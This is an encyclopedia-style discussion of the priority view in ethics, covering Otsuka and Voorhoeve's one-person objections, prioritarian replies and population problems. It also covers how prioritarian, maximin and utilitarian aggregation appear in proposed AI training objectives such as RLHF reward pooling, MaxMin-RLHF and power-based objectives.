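Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, used one-person cases to argue against the priority view from an egalitarian position. The encyclopedia entry gives figures for one such case. Anandi has an even chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment, and needs treatment before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment leaves her at 4 if she develops it and at 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment leaves her at 2 if she develops the severe one and at 10 if she develops the slight one.

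Anandi's expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second. With the square root as g, the ex post scores are 2.323 and 2.288, so an ex post prioritarian gives her the first treatment, even though it is the worse prospect for her and nobody else gains from it.

Now suppose that Bernard is certain to develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Doctors can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The prioritarian compares the same four square roots and treats Bernard. Egalitarians can agree with that choice, because Bernard is worse off than Chimwala and has a competing claim to treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that a prioritarian must treat Anandi for the severe impairment for the same reason.

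A doctor who treated Anandi for the slight impairment could tell her, however things turned out, that this had been the best choice for her on the information available. A doctor who treated Chimwala could not say this to Bernard, because that treatment was never in Bernard's interest. Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons by weighing one person's losses against another's gains as if they all fell within a single life. In a later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve accuse ex post prioritarians of the opposite mistake, which is to ignore the unity of the individual by treating one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people with conflicting interests.

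This argument depends on Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve adopt by measuring well-being through idealised preferences between gambles. If Anandi's prospects were worth the average of the square roots, the treatment for the severe impairment would be both morally better and better for her. Broome criticises Otsuka and Voorhoeve for assuming the hypothesis in a paper meant to refute prioritarianism, and for not saying which of Harsanyi's premises they reject. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection therefore applies to prioritarians who share their measure, but it doesn't show that every prioritarian must choose against Anandi's interests.

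Ex ante prioritarians avoid the objection even with that measure, since they give Anandi the treatment with the higher expected level. Otsuka and Voorhoeve raise another case against them. One of two children, Frank and Gwyneth, will become disabled, and each is equally likely to be the one. In the city, the disabled child will be at a level of 39 and the healthy one at 60. In the suburb, they will be at 30 and 70. Each child's expected level is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so an ex ante prioritarian moves to the suburb, knowing that one child will end up at 30 and the other at 70.

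### Prioritarian replies

Parfit replies with a hybrid view on which benefits matter more both when people are actually worse off and when they are worse off in expectation. He tests it on a choice between a treatment that would certainly let Jack live to 70 and one that would give him an even chance of living to 90 or to 60. The risky treatment might just be justified. In a second version, Jill would get the possible gain and Jack would bear the possible loss, so either Jack dies at 60 and Jill at 70, or Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90.

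Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the risk is harder to justify in the second version, and the hybrid implies the same. The risky treatment gives Jack a life expectancy of 75 in the first version but only 65 in the second, where Jill's is 80. Under the hybrid, Jack's poor prospect counts against the treatment, although the possible lifespans are the same in both versions.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider this hybrid more plausible than either the ex post or the ex ante view, but not good enough. It can still recommend acting against the interests of the only person affected. It also cannot distinguish Frank and Gwyneth from Helen and Isaac, two children whose interests never conflict because they will either both be disabled or both be healthy. The well-being levels in the city and the suburb are the same in the two cases, and so are each child's prospects, so the expected levels and the average prioritarian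 scores are the same too.

Parfit would answer that this difference doesn't matter. If Frank turned out disabled in the suburb, he could complain that the city would have helped him when he was badly off, and Helen could make the same complaint. An egalitarian might also have a reason to choose the city for Helen and Isaac, since disabled children would be worse off than most other people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve grant this, but they set other people aside to test whether low absolute levels of well-being alone justify the choice.

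Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, describes cases where prioritarianism recommends an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and gives everyone a worse prospect. Suppose, in the case of Helen and Isaac, that the city instead leaves both at 59 if healthy, and at 40 and 38 if disabled. The suburb still gives them 70 each or 30 each, so it is perfectly equal either way. It also has a higher expected total (100 against 98) and gives both children better prospects. An ex post prioritarian using the square root nevertheless chooses the city, which has an average score of 13.93 against the suburb's 13.84. The only argument for this choice is that it protects against the worst outcome, and a critic who thinks expected well-being already gives that outcome its due weight will not accept it.

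Some prioritarians apply priority only to conflicts between people, so Anandi gets the treatment with the higher expected level and Bernard still comes before Chimwala. Williams (2012), in *The Priority View Bites the Dust?*, distinguishes telic and deontic versions of the priority view and argues that differences between one-person and many-person conflicts do not refute all of them. This restriction needs careful wording. If treating Anandi for the slight impairment also imposed a trivial loss on a stranger, there would be a conflict, and a simple version of the rule could switch her treatment because of that loss.

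Holtug judges acts by their actual outcomes instead of their prospects. On his view, the right treatment for Anandi is the one for the impairment she will actually develop. That treatment is also best for her, so morality and self-interest cannot diverge. Her doctor still has to choose without knowing which impairment that is. Holtug leaves this choice to a separate decision procedure, selected for how well it brings about good outcomes. If that procedure sometimes requires doctors to maximise the expected prioritarian score, the original problem will recur when they choose a treatment.

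The remaining reply is to accept that Anandi should get the treatment for the severe impairment. Parfit thinks people should be cautious when deciding for someone whose wishes they don't know, and may have to avoid risks that she could rationally take for herself. If Anandi were conscious and chose the other treatment, he would respect her choice. Holtug similarly suggests that a benefit to a child is more urgent in a future where the child is badly off than in one where the child flourishes. For someone who shares that judgement, the one-person case is an application of the priority view, not a counterexample.

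### Changing populations

All these arguments assume that the same people exist whatever happens. If prioritarians simply add up scores for populations of different sizes, they face what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism has this implication too, but under the priority view it takes fewer additional people. Suppose that a life at zero adds nothing and that g is the square root. Ten billion people at 100 then have the same score as a hundred billion people at 1, although the smaller population has ten times the total well-being. Under utilitarianism, it would take a thousand billion people at 1 to match them. Prioritarians can avoid the conclusion by averaging the scores or by counting only lives above some positive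 level as improvements, though each proposal has serious problems. In 2012 Parfit responded by restricting the view to cases where the same people exist in every outcome. But earlier in the same article he had used it to explain why fifteen people suffering a hundred years of agony each is worse than a billion people suffering one minute each, and those two worlds do not contain the same people.

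## Priority to the worse off in proposed AI objectives

An AI system that serves many people needs some rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies such a rule even if nobody chose it. Labellers pick the output they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. They usually pool the choices without recording who made which, so each output gets a single score even when labellers disagree about it.

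*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that pooling labellers' preferences in RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's positions on everyone's ballots. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, and that users ask the finished model the same kinds of question as the labellers saw. Under these assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone as drawing a labeller at random for each question and giving the answer that labeller would pick.

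This rule is not utilitarian. In an example adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer another by 10. The second answer's average utility is 2.3 units higher. But in the standard model of noisy choice, users who prefer an answer by 1 unit pick it only 73% of the time, so the first answer is chosen in 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. The result would be the same if the minority preferred the second answer by 1,000 units.

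Aouad and colleagues want the reward to track average utility, and they justify this with Harsanyi's theorem. But their utilities describe definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's describe gambles, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The difference matters because, as Broome pointed out, a sum of Harsanyi's utilities can be a prioritarian formula. The theorem does not support adding up whatever utilities a reward model learns.

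Their remedy is to train the reward model to predict only which answer most people pick, not how often they pick it. On 200 simulated users built from survey interviews, this cut disagreement with the true average from about 12% of comparisons to 8%. The method is guaranteed to work only if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. They aren't in the example above, where the new method also chooses the first answer because it wins 51% of comparisons.

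### Proposals that favour the worse off

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) proposed social welfare functions as an ideal benchmark for AI systems that take everyone they affect into account. Its two main examples are the utilitarian sum and maximin, which lie at opposite ends of the range that prioritarian functions cover.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies maximin to groups. The method sorts labellers into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the AI system to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. It doesn't protect a person the system serves badly if the rest of their group does well. The result also depends on how many groups the developers look for. When Aouad and colleagues used the sorting step to estimate average preferences, it worked better with two groups than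 with three or five.

Tan and colleagues mention prioritarianism by name. They list "prioritarian, egalitarian, or contractualist" methods as alternatives to weighting everyone's stated preferences equally in cases where a majority's preferences would exclude others and cause harm or injustice. Most of the other proposals come from welfare economics or voting theory and use terms such as inequality aversion or Nash welfare, even when their formulas are prioritarian.

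Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the utilitarian sum but add a floor below which no person's utility may fall. They prove that the best policy under such floors maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise end up below their floor. This is closer to a sufficiency rule than to the priority view, because two people above their floors count equally however much their utilities differ. They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Under the utilitarian optimum and under pooled RLHF, some of these people did worse than if the system had chosen between responses at random. Floors prevented this but reduced average utility, and higher floors reduced it more.

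Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) use the γ family itself in *When to Ask a Question*, which concerns how many questions a model should ask before it answers. Each question takes the user some effort, and the model guesses whatever it has not asked about. A utilitarian model guesses in line with the taste it estimates to be more likely, which serves people with unusual tastes badly. Park and colleagues apply γ ex post, to the utilities users end up with, and find that a model with a higher γ may hedge by mixing features that suit different tastes. In their theoretical model, the best number of questions can first rise with γ and then fall back to zero. Near maximin, the objective depends on how many users the model guesses entirely wrong for, and asking questions does not reduce that number.

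They also ran a simulation with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. In the paper's formula, each user starts at 10 and loses 1 for each wrong guess and 0.3 for each question. The reported best number of questions was 4 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 5 and 10 at γ = 10. The last figure does not fit the formula. A model that asks nothing and guesses that the user likes none of the ten makes exactly two mistakes, leaving everyone at 8. Asking all ten questions leaves everyone at 7, which no prioritarian could prefer. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that greater concern for the worse off calls for more questions.

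### Levelling down in machine learning

Many definitions of fairness in machine learning require a system to perform equally well for different groups, for example by making the same proportion of errors. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that developers often meet such requirements by levelling down. Suppose a screening program misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another, and nobody knows how to improve it for the second group. Developers can still equalise the rates by making the program miss 20% in both. More cancers go undetected and no patient gains, so the case has the same structure as Parfit's example of blinding the sighted. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend minimum standards of performance for every group instead.

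A prioritarian would also reject the equalised program, but would not automatically give priority to the group with more errors, which might be richer and healthier overall. The weight on a missed cancer should depend on how well the patient's life goes, which error rates do not measure.

Under a more recent objective, levelling down can count as an improvement on balance. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) considers scoring an output by users' average utility minus α times the standard deviation, which measures how widely their utilities spread. Suppose ten users are all at 5 and one of them rises to 15. The average rises by 1, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3, so for any α above one third the score falls although nobody has lost anything. Bringing that user back down to 5 would then raise the score, and only a strong egalitarian in Parfit's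 sense could accept that as an improvement on balance. The paper also discusses Nash welfare, the average of the logarithms of people's utilities. This is the prioritarian function with γ = 1, and levelling down never increases it.

### Priority in power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that has the full structure of the priority view but applies it to power instead of well-being. Power here means the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI system forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have.

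For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that a person would reach it if they tried. It then raises these probabilities to a power above 1 (the experiment uses squares) and adds them up. The result, X, is roughly the number of goals the person can reach. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, has an X of 1, because they can reach each result with probability 1/2, and four squares of 1/2 add up to 1. This gives the system an incentive to make people's options reliable as well as numerous.

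The score for a situation is −(Σ X^−ξ)^η, where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the objective favours people with little power. The exponent η, which is slightly above 1, discourages the system from trading people's power at one time against their power at another. It does not affect which of two distributions ranks higher at a single moment.

With ξ = 1, two people who can each reach 4 goals give a sum of 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5. If one can reach 16 and the other only 1, the sum is 1/16 + 1, or 1.06. The minus sign makes the smaller sum score higher, so (4, 4) ranks above (16, 1), even though it has 8 reachable goals in total rather than 17. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits, the number of times X doubles starting from 1. On that scale the pairs are (2, 2) and (4, 0). Both total 4 bits, so moving from (4, 0) to (2, 2) is a transfer that the Pigou–Dalton principle favours.

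They require Pigou–Dalton because they don't want the system to concentrate power among a few people. They also require separability, which they call "independence of unconcerned agents". Separability helps engineers in practice because a system can estimate a sum over people from a random sample. The resulting curve, applied to X, is −1/X, which is the γ family's curve for γ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have two options each, the sum of 1/X is 1. If one of them loses an option, that person's term alone rises to 1, so no gain to the other can make up for it. But gains to two or more other people can outweigh the loss. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to a single option while the other two rise to ten each, the sum falls to 1.2, which the objective counts as an improvement.

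The larger difference from the priority view is that the objective gives priority to people with less power, who are not always the people with lower well-being. A rich person with severe depression may have many options and a very bad life, while a monk with few options may be content, yet the objective gives priority to the monk. Heitzig and Potham regard power as essential for well-being, which is plausible on average, but the priority view concerns how well each particular life goes.

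In all five runs of their experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, with no information about where the person wanted to go. The simulation included only one person, so it does not test how the objective trades one person's power against another's.

### What the data would have to supply

An objective that gives priority in well-being needs to know how well off people are. Suppose that a developer has to choose between three policies for a system with ten users:

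| Policy | Users' levels | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest level | Sum of square roots, 10 added to every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight at 9, two at 1 | 74 | 26.00 | 1 | 41.50 |
| B | eight at 8, two at 4 | 72 | 26.63 | 4 | 41.42 |
| C | all ten at 5 | 50 | 22.36 | 5 | 38.73 |

A is best under utilitarianism, B under prioritarianism with the square root, and C under maximin. If the developer adds 10 to every level, the utilitarian ranking stays the same, but A now ranks above B under the prioritarian rule. Moving the zero similarly changed the ranking under the logarithm in the example of Nagel's children.

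A reward learned from comparisons does not determine which set of levels is right, because comparisons reveal only differences between the scores of outputs. Scores of 3 and 5 for two answers predict the same choices as scores of 13 and 15. Aouad and colleagues could recover utilities only "up to the choice of origin", even with the exact choice probabilities of their simulated users.

The problem gets worse when a developer learns a separate reward for each user, because each reward then has its own arbitrary constant. If the developer adds 10 only to the rewards of the two users who do worst under A, the lowest levels become 9 under A, 8 under B and 5 under C. Maximin now picks A as well. The utilitarian ranking still doesn't change, because every total rises by the same 20 units.

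Researchers therefore have to choose a zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues set it at the utility a person would get if the system chose at random between two outputs. This is a reasonable baseline for judging whether a system harms someone, but it is unrelated to how well that person's life is going. It also gives negative levels to people who do worse than this baseline, and neither the square root nor the logarithm works for negative numbers.

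Utilitarians can ignore where each user's scale has its zero but not the size of its units, since doubling one user's scores doubles that user's influence on the sum. Ge and colleagues stipulate that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. In the usual choice models, that strength comes from how consistently a person picks one kind of output over another, so a decisive person with trivial preferences counts for more than a hesitant person with a lot at stake.

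Objectives that are sensitive to inequality also need more data from each person. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the output with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary around that average. If half the users want the exact opposite of what the other half want, every comparison splits them evenly, whatever they disagree about. Two comparisons per person are enough in principle to recover the whole distribution of preferences, provided developers record which answers came from the same person. A single question that asks whether the person strongly prefers one output is also enough in principle.

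Better data of this kind would still describe preferences between outputs. Tan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgements about what is good overall, and note that a labeller's answer may express either. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. This may be a fair guide to their enjoyment, but it leaves out any legal or moral objections they have. Preferences between outputs also don't show how well off users are, which a prioritarian needs to know. Someone with an excellent life may dislike a chatbot's style that a destitute person likes, so an objective that gives extra weight to dissatisfied users can favour the better off.

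Someone also has to choose γ. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine asked people to judge compromises between groups with different preferences. Participants strongly favoured compromises that maximise the product of the groups' utilities over those that maximise the sum. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so this is some evidence that people find γ = 1 more acceptable than γ = 0, but it doesn't show that they would prefer 1 to 0.5 or 2. The researchers also interpret the product as a contractualist rule, which looks for terms everyone could agree to. A person could favour it for that reason without thinking that benefits to the worse off matter more.

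### An assistant with a single user

The objection from one-person cases also applies to personal assistants. Suppose an assistant using Heitzig and Potham's objective can either leave its only user with 4 reachable goals for certain or take an even chance of 16 or 2. The gamble is better on average, both in goals (9 against 4) and in bits (2.5 against 2), but the certain option still scores higher when ξ = 1 and η = 1.1 (−0.22 against −0.26). If expected bits measure how good a prospect is for the user, an assistant that chooses the certain option acts against the interests of the only person affected, as the ex post prioritarian does with Anandi's treatment.

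A developer could avoid this by applying the weighting only where people's interests conflict, as some prioritarians recommend. The assistant would then take the gamble for its user.

This restriction requires the developer to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. When an assistant giving financial advice doesn't know how its user's investments will turn out, only that user's prospects are at stake. A chatbot may also not know whether its user has common or unusual tastes, but the developer's policy will apply to users of both kinds, and always guessing the common taste benefits one group at the expense of the other. Hedging in the way Park and colleagues describe can therefore be a fair compromise between users, while the same caution about a single user's investments could simply leave that user with a worse prospect.
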